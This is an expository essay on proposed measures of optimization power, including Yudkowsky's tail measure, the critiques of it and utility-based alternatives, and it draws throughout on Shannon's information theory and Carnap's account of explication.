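# Measures of optimization power and the search for theorems that rest on them

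## What optimization power means and what a coding limit is

Optimization power measures how strongly a process pushes outcomes toward a goal. The process may be a person planning a route, natural selection acting on a population, or an algorithm adjusting a neural network. People often compare such processes informally, as when they call one search more thorough than another. Several writers have tried to replace these informal comparisons with a quantity, usually in bits.

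The search for a measure of optimization power takes information theory as its model. "Information" was a loose word until 1948, when the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave it a numerical measure and proved what that measure implies for telegraphs, telephones and other means of sending messages. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether something similar is possible for optimization. That would require a sensible numerical measure and, harder to find, useful theorems that rest on it, as Shannon's theorems rest on his measure of information.

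### Outcomes, baselines and preferences

Suppose a player wants a high number from an eight-sided die with faces numbered 1 to 8. The eight faces are the possible outcomes. Nearly every proposed measure also uses three other ingredients.

The baseline distribution p gives the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimization takes place. For one roll of a fair eight-sided die, p assigns 1/8 to each face. Optimization is whatever moves the result away from p and toward the high numbers, such as permission to roll again or a weight hidden in the die. In more complicated cases, the baseline is harder to define. It could describe what happens if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action, and the two can differ.

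A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best, here from 1 up to 8, without specifying how much better one is than another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines a tail measure using only an ordering and a baseline. The measure is minus log2 of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. A roll of 7 scores 2 bits, because a fair eight-sided die shows 7 or 8 a quarter of the time.

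A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and these numbers also determine preferences between gambles. Suppose the player can choose between a certain 7 and a coin flip between 6 and 8. The ordering of the outcomes doesn't determine which is better, because utility functions with the same ordering can rank the two options differently. If the utility of each face is the number on it, the flip has an expected utility of (6 + 8)/2 = 7, and the player is indifferent. If each step up doubles the utility, so that face k has utility 2^k, the flip has an expected utility of (64 + 256)/2 = 160, compared with 128 for the certain 7, and the player prefers the flip.

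Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding three does not change the player's choices. A measure of optimization that changed under this rescaling would depend on an arbitrary convention, much as whether today is "twice as hot" as yesterday depends on the thermometer's scale.

### Bits, entropy and two related quantities

A bit is the unit of information when logarithms are taken to base 2. Shannon credits the word to the statistician J. W. Tukey. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and N such relays, which have 2^N joint positions, can store N bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, capacities add, so two punched cards hold twice as much as one. The logarithm also measures how surprising an outcome is. An outcome of probability x carries −log2 x bits, so each face of a fair eight-sided die carries 3 bits.

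Entropy is the average of that score, or the average uncertainty about a random variable before anyone sees its value:

H = −Σ pᵢ log2 pᵢ

The entropy of the fair die is −8 × (1/8) × log2(1/8) = 3 bits. A weighted die that lands only on 7 or 8, each half the time, has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log2 n, when n outcomes are equally likely. It doesn't depend on which outcomes are preferred. A die that lands only on 1 or 2, each half the time, also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it is poorly optimized for a player who wants high numbers. Measuring optimization with Shannon's quantities therefore requires specifying the goal separately.

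Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Shannon wrote it as H(x) − H_y(x), the entropy of x minus the average entropy of x that remains once y is known, though the name came later. If a friend looks at the fair eight-sided die and reports only whether it shows more than 4, the uncertainty about the roll drops from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information between the roll and the report is 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the die also removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the report, which is all the uncertainty there was.

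KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log2(qᵢ/pᵢ)

If q is the weighted die and p is the fair one, the sum is 2 × (1/2) × log2((1/2)/(1/8)) = 2 bits. Swapping the dice makes the divergence infinite, because the fair die can land on faces that the weighted die never shows. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

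### The limit of compression

A coding limit is a theorem that gives the best achievable performance on a task in terms of a single quantity. The converse half proves that no method can beat this bound, and the achievability half proves that methods can get arbitrarily close to it. Shannon's first example concerns compression, which means recording messages in as few binary digits as possible without losing information.

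He considers a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The obvious code gives every letter two digits. A better one gives the common letters short codewords:

| Letter | Probability | Codeword | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver needs no spaces between them. For example, 0100110 can only be 0, 10, 0, 110, which is ABAC. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 digits per letter, so a thousand letters take about 1,750 digits instead of 2,000. The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits per letter, and Shannon's source coding theorem implies that no lossless code for long messages from this source can average fewer than 1.75 digits per letter.

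The example also shows what KL divergence measures in practice. The two-digit code would be ideal if all four letters were equally likely. Because they are not, the code wastes an average of 0.25 digits per letter, which equals the KL divergence of the true distribution from the uniform one.

The code's average length equals the entropy here because every probability is a power of 1/2. A source that emits 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits per symbol, but a code that handles one symbol at a time must use at least one digit for each. The best code for pairs of symbols averages 0.645 digits per symbol, and the best code for triples averages 0.533. Longer blocks bring the average down toward 0.469, but never below it.

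Shannon's argument for achievability counts the messages that a source is likely to produce. In a long message of N symbols from a source of entropy H, each letter nearly always appears about as often as its probability predicts, so only about 2^(HN) messages are likely. Numbering them takes about HN binary digits. The remaining messages get longer labels, but they are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average length. For the converse, he notes that a lossless encoder must be reversible, so the encoded signal has as much entropy as the source, and each binary digit can carry at most one bit of entropy.

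### The limit of communication through noise

Shannon's second limit concerns noisy channels. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. The receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender transmitted is 0.081 bits per digit. Subtracting this from the one bit sent per digit leaves a mutual information of 0.919 bits per digit, or 919 bits per second. Shannon rejects simply subtracting the ten wrong digits to get 990 bits per second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. That method would also give 500 bits per second for a line of pure noise, since half the digits match by chance, although flipping a coin at the receiving end would match just as many.

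The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution can produce. This line reaches that maximum when 0 and 1 are sent equally often, so its capacity is 919 bits per second.

The noisy channel theorem shows that capacity is a sharp limit on reliable communication. If a source produces information at a rate no higher than capacity, some code can transmit it with errors as rare as one likes. If the source produces more than capacity, every code leaves the receiver with an uncertainty at least equal to the excess. The first result is surprising because repetition, the obvious way to reduce errors, also reduces the rate. Sending each digit three times and taking the majority lowers the error rate on this line from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, but it cuts the transmission rate to a third. Making errors ever rarer this way would push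 the rate toward zero. Shannon proved that better codes can keep reducing errors without lowering the rate further.

Shannon proved this without constructing such a code. His proof assigns messages to signals at random and averages the error over all possible assignments. Below capacity, the chance that a second message could also have produced the received signal approaches zero as signals get longer. The average error therefore becomes small, and at least one code must do as well as the average. Shannon conceded that building codes by following the proof is generally impractical.

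Shannon showed that a code can reach the limit exactly in one case. In his example, noise affects binary digits in blocks of seven. It either leaves a block unchanged or flips exactly one digit, and all eight possibilities are equally likely. Identifying which of the eight occurred takes log2 8 = 3 bits, so at most 7 − 3 = 4 bits per block can get through. A code that he attributes to Richard Hamming puts four message digits and three check digits in each block. The three checks, read as a binary number, give the position of the error, so the receiver can correct every error and still get the maximum of four message bits per block.

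In both theorems, the task is defined independently of the theory. A telegraph company wants short messages and few mistakes whether or not anyone has defined entropy. The theorems show that the best possible result on each task depends on the source or the channel through just one number, a claim that could have been false.

### What justifies a definition

Shannon also argued for entropy without mentioning codes. He listed three properties a measure of uncertainty should have. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. And if a choice is split into two successive choices, the original uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the first choice plus the weighted average uncertainty of the second. He proved that only −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, up to the choice of unit, has all three properties.

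Shannon wrote that his uniqueness theorem and its assumptions were "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served chiefly to make his definitions plausible. "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." Similarly, he saw the noisy channel theorem as the main justification for his definition of capacity. This matters for measures of optimization because axioms are much easier to find than implications. A writer can list reasonable-sounding properties and find a formula that satisfies them, but still have a number with no use.

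The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a similar standard. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described explication, the replacement of a vague concept (the explicandum) by an exact one. In a passage quoted in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015), he lists four requirements for the new concept: "(1) similarity to the explicandum; (2) exactness; (3) fruitfulness; (4) simplicity." According to the summary of Carnap in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015), a concept is fruitful if it allows people to formulate many laws or generalizations. For a mathematical concept, these are theorems. Dutilh Novaes and Reck regard fruitfulness as arguably the most important of the four requirements for Carnap, and also as the one he developed least.

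For Carnap, a new concept's fruitfulness can matter more than its similarity to the old one. His example is the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept that excludes them because the new one was more useful for research. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that such a replacement changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, he replied that many such problems exist because ordinary language is imprecise, and that it is reasonable to replace a confused problem with a sharper one. He thought a vague concept has no single correct replacement, only more and less useful ones.

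A measure of optimization power can therefore clash with intuition, for example by ranking some lucky accident above some patient effort, and still be a good concept if enough follows from it. Agreement with intuition is also not sufficient. *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to the LessWrong essay, requires, among other things, that a measure be "interesting", meaning that it should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility functions directly. This requirement is close to Carnap's third, and the sequel treats it as the most important on its list and the hardest to formalize.

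A measure can be fruitful, and can meet Shannon's standard, to different degrees. At minimum, it should have an exact definition that gives sensible answers in simple cases like the die. It is more fruitful if it appears in a theorem that does more than restate the definition, such as a bound on how far any process with limited information can improve on the baseline. A full coding limit would use a number computed from the task to fix the best achievable result, for some class of tasks that people care about independently, and would prove that some process comes arbitrarily close to that result. There are arguments that the existing measures lack the structure such a theorem needs, though some bounds proved since 2000 come close to one. *Optimisation Measures* suggests that the analogy may put form over substance, and that the search should perhaps start from clear uses for a measure, as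 Shannon's started from the telegraph.

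## Optimization as the improbability of an outcome

Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed the tail measure to put human engineers, natural selection and future AI systems on one scale, and to provide a rule for when to call something an optimizer. He first described it in *Optimization* (2008), using a Toyota Corolla as his example. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange them make a vehicle of any kind. Even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always produce a worse car. The Corolla isn't optimal, since faster and safer designs exist, but its designers still had to hit a very small target. The tail measure is the size of that target on a logarithmic scale.

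### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

For a finite set of outcomes, Yudkowsky finds the baseline probability by counting: he divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all outcomes. For the eight-sided die, this gives the following scores:

| Roll | Rolls at least as good | Share of all rolls | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
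| 7 | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

Each additional bit of optimization halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes log2(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. When they aren't, baseline probabilities take the place of the count:

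OP(x) = −log2 Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

Molecular biologists use the same formula to measure how rarely a random molecule does a job at least as well as a given one, and they call the result functional information.

Ties count as "at least as good", which can lower a score considerably. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) ranks the outcomes of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two heads.

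The amount of optimization does not depend on how much is at stake. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions were equally likely beforehand, forcing the switch into the position that saves the world counts as 1 bit of optimization, the same as forcing a fair coin to land heads.

### What Yudkowsky wanted from the number

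In Bayesian terms, the score measures how surprising an outcome would be if no optimizer were at work. A 20-bit outcome would have about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for an optimizer.

That argument requires knowing what the optimizer prefers. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string. The outcome scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that string, and any other string would score the same for a mind that wanted it. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the digits needed to describe the preference. A sender can transmit the 30 flips directly, in 30 binary digits, or describe a mind's goals and power and then transmit only what the receiver can't predict from them. Describing a preference for one random-looking string also takes about 30 digits, so the sender gains nothing. If all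 30 flips are heads, "it wants heads" is a much shorter message. The same puzzle arises for any system that changes over time, since an observer can always claim that it was optimizing for whatever state it ended in. In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), Altair considers this virtually identical to a puzzle about random sequences that probability theory has already resolved.

Yudkowsky also uses message length to judge when to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The stance is worthwhile if mentioning goals shortens the description and no better description leaves them out. A coin that always lands heads doesn't meet this criterion, because "it always lands heads" describes it without mentioning a goal. The chess computer Deep Blue does meet it. As Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization*,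 an opponent can predict Deep Blue's victory much more easily than its moves or the final position. The stance's usefulness also depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need it for human beings, because such a mind could predict a brain the way people predict a machine.

He did not expect anyone to compute exact scores for most real problems. He compared the measure to Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which nobody can do either, and called it a "gold standard" for judging practical methods.

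### Chance alone scores more than zero

The tail measure gives zero only to the worst outcome, so even a process that does no optimizing scores above zero on average. A single fair roll scores 1.09 bits on average, which is the mean of the last column of the table.

With a continuous baseline, such as a point drawn at random from an interval, the average is higher. Suppose no two outcomes tie, and let U be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as a random draw. A tenth of all draws land in the top tenth and half land in the top half, so U is uniform between 0 and 1. The average score is

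E[−log2 U] = ∫₀¹ −log2 u du = log2 e ≈ 1.44 bits

Statisticians know this result from significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. The tail measure is minus log2 of a p-value, with "good" in place of "extreme" and "no optimizer" as the hypothesis. In *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, Greenland and Rafi (2020) describe the 1.44 bits as the expected noise in such a score. The statistician I. J. Good subtracted this noise in the 1950s, but Greenland and Rafi choose not to because small scores would then become negative.

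Negative scores are less of a problem in a measure of optimization. Altair says the average state should perhaps score zero and the worst state less than zero. He sets the default at 1 bit, which is the score of the median outcome, and the mean score is 1.44 bits.

He prefers to avoid the problem by comparing two states. His "relative optimization" is the later state's score minus the earlier state's, so a system that stays where it is gets zero, and one that moves from the median to the top eighth gets 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Some systems climb the ranking by default, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a crater when lower positions rank higher. For these, Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) subtracts the average gain over a set of starting conditions. The original measure lacks this correction, and *Optimisation Measures* proves that it violates the requirement of a zero score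 when nothing changes, as well as requirements about expected utility.

### Why improbability is only half of the evidence

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's argument about evidence contains the fallacy behind p-values. To judge whether an optimizer was at work, a Bayesian uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the exact outcome given an optimizer divided by its probability given none. The tail measure groups the outcome with all better ones and ignores how an optimizer would behave. Suppose every possible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits would have a tail probability of only 1/1,024 under chance, yet it would prove that no optimizer was involved.

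The same reader conceded that the argument works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. If the optimizer's score is uniform between 0 and 100 bits, its density is 1/100 per bit. With a continuous baseline, chance produces a score of s with density ln 2 × 2^−s. The likelihood ratio is then 2^s/(100 ln 2), or about 2^s/69. A 10-bit outcome therefore favors the optimizer by 15 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and an outcome below about 6 bits is evidence against an optimizer. Each additional bit still doubles the odds, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

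Statisticians have also found limits that don't depend on one specific alternative hypothesis. Greenland and Rafi cite a result that a p-value p below 0.37 can multiply the odds against the tested hypothesis by at most 1/(−e p ln p), under certain restrictions on the alternative hypotheses. For a 10-bit score, this maximum is about 54.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) compares p-values with e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. An e-value works like the payout of a fair one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, so the bettor can't expect to gain if the hypothesis is true. The inverse of a p-value generally fails this condition. For the fair die, the inverse tail probabilities run from 1 to 8 and average 2.72. If they were used as payouts, a one-dollar bet that an optimizer was present would return $2.72 on average even when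 there was none.

If an observer learns only that the outcome was at least this good, the score still limits the evidence for an optimizer. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 2 to the power of the score, because an optimizer's probability of doing so well can't exceed 1. A 10-bit score therefore gives at most 10 bits of evidence, and gives all 10 only if an optimizer was certain to do at least as well.

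### Trials, time and resources

Many readers objected that the measure ignores effort. One commented on *Optimization* that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, is usually the best algorithm if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources.

Random sampling can also score well if it is repeated enough. If a process draws N times from a continuous baseline and keeps the best result, its average score is about log2 N + 0.83 bits when N is large. The average is 10.8 bits for a thousand draws and 20.8 for a million. A 20-bit result could therefore come from good design or from a million random draws.

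The dispute resumed when the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked whether anyone had a rigorous and agreed measure. In the discussion, a defender of the tail measure argued that it includes resources indirectly, because it scores the outcome a system actually achieves. An AI that will be destroyed in a year scores zero if its exhaustive search needs longer than that. The critic granted most of this but pointed out that exhaustive search scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The defender replied that the score should apply to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

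In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky distinguishes power from efficiency and suggests measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. By that measure, evolution has a lot of optimization power but little intelligence, since it needed millions of species and vast amounts of time to produce its designs. Altair later proposed reserving "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit of time. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, adopts this usage in its reference page, also titled *Optimization*.

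Dividing the score by the number of draws, however, makes the shortest search look the most efficient, because the score grows only with the logarithm of that number. A single blind draw scores 1.44 bits on average, while the best of a million draws scores about 0.00002 bits per draw.

Accounting for resources also leaves out the structure of the problem. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader named Toby described two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. A reader of Armstrong's essay compared subtraction with the problem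 of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Random guessing can have the same chance of success in both, but only subtraction has a known fast method for every case.

Yudkowsky replied to Toby that alternating bits are easy only for someone who sees the pattern. A searcher who can only submit strings and learn whether they pass would find it the harder task. People who see the pattern think of the short program so quickly that they don't notice they searched for it. He thinks that how impressive a solution looks to humans is complicated, and that a theory of it should build on the simpler notion of optimization.

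Yudkowsky made a similar point with checkers. Researchers had recently written a program that provably plays perfectly from the starting position. He argued that if having a mechanical solution meant a task needed no optimization, then perfect checkers would need none. Some readers thought he accepted that conclusion, so he clarified that he considers the program the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers, "if not maximally efficient".

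An optimizer can also score very low despite enormous effort. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and harnesses a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. These cases are consistent with the definition, which depends only on the outcome and not on how it came about. But they make "power" a misleading name for the measure, and they show that it is less useful to algorithm designers, who usually want to know what resources a solution requires.

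### The choice of baseline

The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes an example with two buttons, one that makes the world perfect and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the tail measure gives far more bits for the perfect world. The size of that gap depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world without the buttons, a perfect world is extremely unlikely, so its score is very high. If the baseline is a person who presses one of the two buttons at random, a perfect world has a probability of 1/2 and scores 1 bit.

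The reader who proposed the example anticipated this fix and thought it only moves the problem to the choice of baseline. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a good baseline would reflect that. But setting the right default probabilities would require knowing what makes some goals harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

Counting outcomes still requires choosing a baseline. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader considered the search for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. Expanding the search from all programs under one gigabyte to all programs under ten makes little difference to its difficulty, but adds 72 billion bits to the score for the same solution. This is because the larger space contains about 2^72,000,000,000 times as many programs, and none of the additional ones is shorter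 than the solution. A baseline that favors short programs (a Solomonoff prior) would largely remove this effect, but it would also make the score depend on the programming language, since a program short in one language may be long in another.

Garrett Baker, another participant in the 2023 discussion, objected that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understands exactly how an agent works can predict where it will end up, so the outcome doesn't surprise them and the agent seems to have stopped optimizing. Altair replied that the measure is relative to a prior by design. It concerns how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was present, whether or not anyone believes this. An agent is therefore no less of an optimizer when an observer learns how it works and finds its success less surprising.

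Altair accepts that the choice of prior depends partly on purpose. In his introductory draft, space probes land all over a foggy planet and then roll toward the same spots. This surprises observers who expect a smooth surface, but not those who know about the craters. He concludes that there is not always an objective way to measure optimization, because the result depends on what one wants to measure against.

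Another reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* bases the probability on an experiment instead of an observer's beliefs. Suppose a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without a tidying robot, and the robot makes it tidy. The robot scores 11 bits, even if the observer knows everything about it, because the score uses only the probability for the room without the robot. One could estimate this probability by setting up the same messy room many times without the robot.

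This makes the score measurable in principle, but in practice only when the score is small and the situation is repeatable. An 11-bit score requires thousands of runs without the robot, a 20-bit score requires millions, and nobody can rerun the history of life on Earth. The experimenter must also decide what "without the robot" means. If the owner would otherwise have hired a cleaner half the time, the same robot scores only 1 bit.

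Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, sees a deeper difficulty in constructing the baseline. Yudkowsky once described being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline has the friend turning at random at every intersection, but Yudkowsky doesn't believe this will happen, because he knows his friend is trying to reach the airport. To construct the baseline, he has to forget the friend's goal while keeping the rest of his beliefs about the world. Demski argues that this requires first deciding which part of the world is the agent, so the measure can be used to test a suspected agent but not to find one. He proposes instead to ask whether an observer would adopt the agent's choice as her own if she learned it. This test uses the observer's actual beliefs, but in its basic form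 it gives only a yes or no answer, not a degree.

Armstrong noticed a related problem in comparing worlds with and without an optimizer. An eight-sided die can land on the same faces in both cases. But a complete description of the world includes whether the optimizer exists, so no outcome in one case is identical to an outcome in the other. Comparing them requires deciding which differences to ignore, and the right choice isn't obvious when the optimizer transforms its surroundings.

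### Difficulty, value and rankings

In his 2012 essay, Armstrong raised a different objection, that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He would not fear an AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better.

One reply called this a feature, because when a lot of optimization yields only a slight improvement, there is little room for optimization in that direction. Another gave an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is then enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits add at most 0.01. Both replies concede that bits don't track value, which is a serious limitation for a person who wants to know how much an AI could change the world.

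This is because the measure uses only a ranking. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) examines what can be done with rankings without a probability distribution or a utility function. If a system keeps changing, someone must choose when to judge it. Averaging over time is impossible because ranks have no sizes to average, and the remaining options, such as taking the best, worst or middle state, give different answers. The essay quotes Altair's response, which is to look only at later states. If an agent cares about having experienced something, its memory of the event is part of the later state.

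Uncertain outcomes are harder to handle because a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine which gamble is better, as with the certain 7 and the coin flip. The essay compares an agent with an even chance of the best and third-best outcomes to one that reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best. Suppose the second agent reaches the second-best outcome with probability 0.9.

The tail measure can settle the comparison by averaging scores, but its verdict depends on the baseline:

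| Baseline | Even chance of best or third | 0.9 chance of second, else fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight equally likely outcomes | 2.21 bits | 1.90 bits |
| Four outcomes, best to worst: 1/8, 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.71 bits | 1.80 bits |

Both rows have the same agents and the same ranking of the four reachable outcomes, but the winner changes. The baseline in effect assigns each outcome a value, and an outcome's rarity under the baseline may be unrelated to how much anyone wants it. The essay also points out that comparing agents by their expected bits over time turns the task into ordinary reward maximization, with bits as the reward. It therefore expresses doubt that a purely ordinal concept of optimization is useful.

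Altair holds that optimization is the movement of a system's state up a ranking, so it needs only the ranking. He thinks utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. But a ranking alone doesn't measure how strongly a system optimizes. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another of Dovetail's reference pages, acknowledges that comparing the strength of two systems' optimization typically requires additional structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

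## Measures that use utilities or compare probability distributions

The tail measure can give a near miss and a poor result the same score. Suppose the baseline makes three outcomes equally likely and a process achieves the second best. The process scores 0.58 bits whether the utilities are 0, 9 and 10 or 0, 1 and 10, although it achieves 90% of the maximum utility in the first case and only 10% in the second. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore looks for a measure that uses utilities.

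Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a measure can rely only on ratios of utility differences, which stay the same when the zero and unit change. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the middle outcome is nine tenths of the way from the worst to the best. Multiplying each utility by ten and adding three gives 3, 93 and 103, and the middle outcome is still nine tenths of the way up.

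One participant in the essay's discussion doubted that any common scale could work, and gave the example of two identical agents, one with an easy goal and the other with an impossible one. A common scale must either rate them equally, although only one succeeds, or rate them differently, although they differ only in their goals. The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably has more optimization power, and that in any case a score for a single goal should not depend on the units.

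### Growth in expected utility

Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, made an early attempt to use utilities. He imagined two processes that achieve the same utility, with the same share of outcomes better than the one achieved. If those better outcomes are only slightly better for the first process but vastly better for the second, the first seems more impressive, yet the tail measure gives both the same score.

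He proposed tracking expected utility over time instead. Let EU be the expected utility of the future at a given moment and EU′ its rate of change. He wanted optimization power to have the same sign as EU′, even when EU is negative. He also wanted constant positive power to make EU grow exponentially, because he thought optimizers naturally improve themselves and so get growing returns.

EU′ alone fails the second condition, since a constant EU′ gives growth in a straight line. The ratio EU′/EU satisfies it but gets the sign wrong when EU is negative and falling, because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive one. Altair tentatively settled on

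OP = EU′ / |EU|

If expected utility is positive and doubles every year, this score stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, per year. Over any period, the scores add up to the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial expected utility, so each doubling adds ln 2, which is one bit.

Changing the unit of utility doesn't change the score, because it multiplies EU′ and EU by the same factor, but moving the zero does. For example, at the moment when EU would have been 1, adding 100 to every utility makes it 101 and lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.0069. The score also becomes infinite as EU crosses zero. Altair considered the absolute value ad hoc, but he defended a natural zero on the grounds that an optimizer with no resources can do nothing, so having none could count as zero utility.

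A commenter replied that this confuses the utility of the present state with the resources for improving later ones. The commenter also rejected the demand for exponential growth, because the power of a self-improving optimizer rises rather than staying constant, and recommended plain EU′. This measure does not depend on the choice of zero for utility, but it again depends on the choice of unit. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a forum post that surveys earlier definitions, describes Altair's attempt as promising but inconclusive.

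Other readers proposed units taken from the problem itself. One suggested dividing by the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's options. In the 2023 discussion, another suggested counting baseline standard deviations, or scaling the gain so that the baseline scores 0 and the best outcome 1. Both of the 2023 proposals ignore the choice of zero and unit, and both respond to the size of utility differences. For a player who is certain to get a 7 on the eight-sided die, they give:

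| Utility of face k | Gain in baseline standard deviations | Share of the possible gain | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1.09 | 71% | 2 bits |
| 2^k | 0.78 | 33% | 2 bits |

The reader who proposed these measures advised abandoning bits as the unit. Utilities can have a distribution of any shape, so a smooth function of utilities has no general relation to the logarithm of a probability.

### Weighting the tail by utility

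*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep the bits. The tail measure uses the share of baseline probability that falls on outcomes at least as good as x. The essay replaces this with a share of baseline expected utility, counting utility from the worst outcome w so that the choice of zero drops out:

OP(x) = −log2 [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over y at least as good as x ] / [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over all y ]

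If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome contributes 4 of the 7 units in the total, so it scores −log2(4/7) = 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together contribute all 7 units, so a process that always produces the middle outcome scores zero, even though it achieves three quarters of the maximum utility.

The measure also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero. The task hasn't changed, but the three possible outcomes now contribute 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, because their utilities are measured from the new worst outcome. The best outcome's score rises to 1.58 bits and the middle one's to 0.58.

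As the impossible outcome gets worse, the real outcomes' weights become nearly equal and each score approaches the ordinary tail score, which removes the information about utilities that the formula was supposed to add. The essay describes this flaw incorrectly when it says that a bad enough impossible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. One reader suggested measuring from the status quo instead of the worst outcome, but if that means the baseline's expected utility, the gains and losses in the denominator cancel and the formula divides by zero.

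### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021) shows in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that any utility function on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a code that gives shorter codewords to outcomes with higher utility. Raising expected utility is then the same task as reducing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome. For example, a code for the state of a building site might give short codewords to states with a finished house and long ones to states with piles of lumber. A builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description.

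To construct the code, he turns the utilities into a probability distribution m, known in machine learning as a softmax distribution:

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

The ideal code for m gives outcome x a codeword of −log2 m(x) digits, ignoring rounding. Let q be the achieved distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes once the optimizer has acted. The average number of digits needed to describe outcomes drawn from q with a code designed for m is the cross-entropy of q and m:

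−Σ q(x) log2 m(x) = log2 Z − Σ q(x) u(x)

The first term on the right does not depend on what the optimizer does, and the second is expected utility. Each additional unit of expected utility therefore shortens the average description by one bit.

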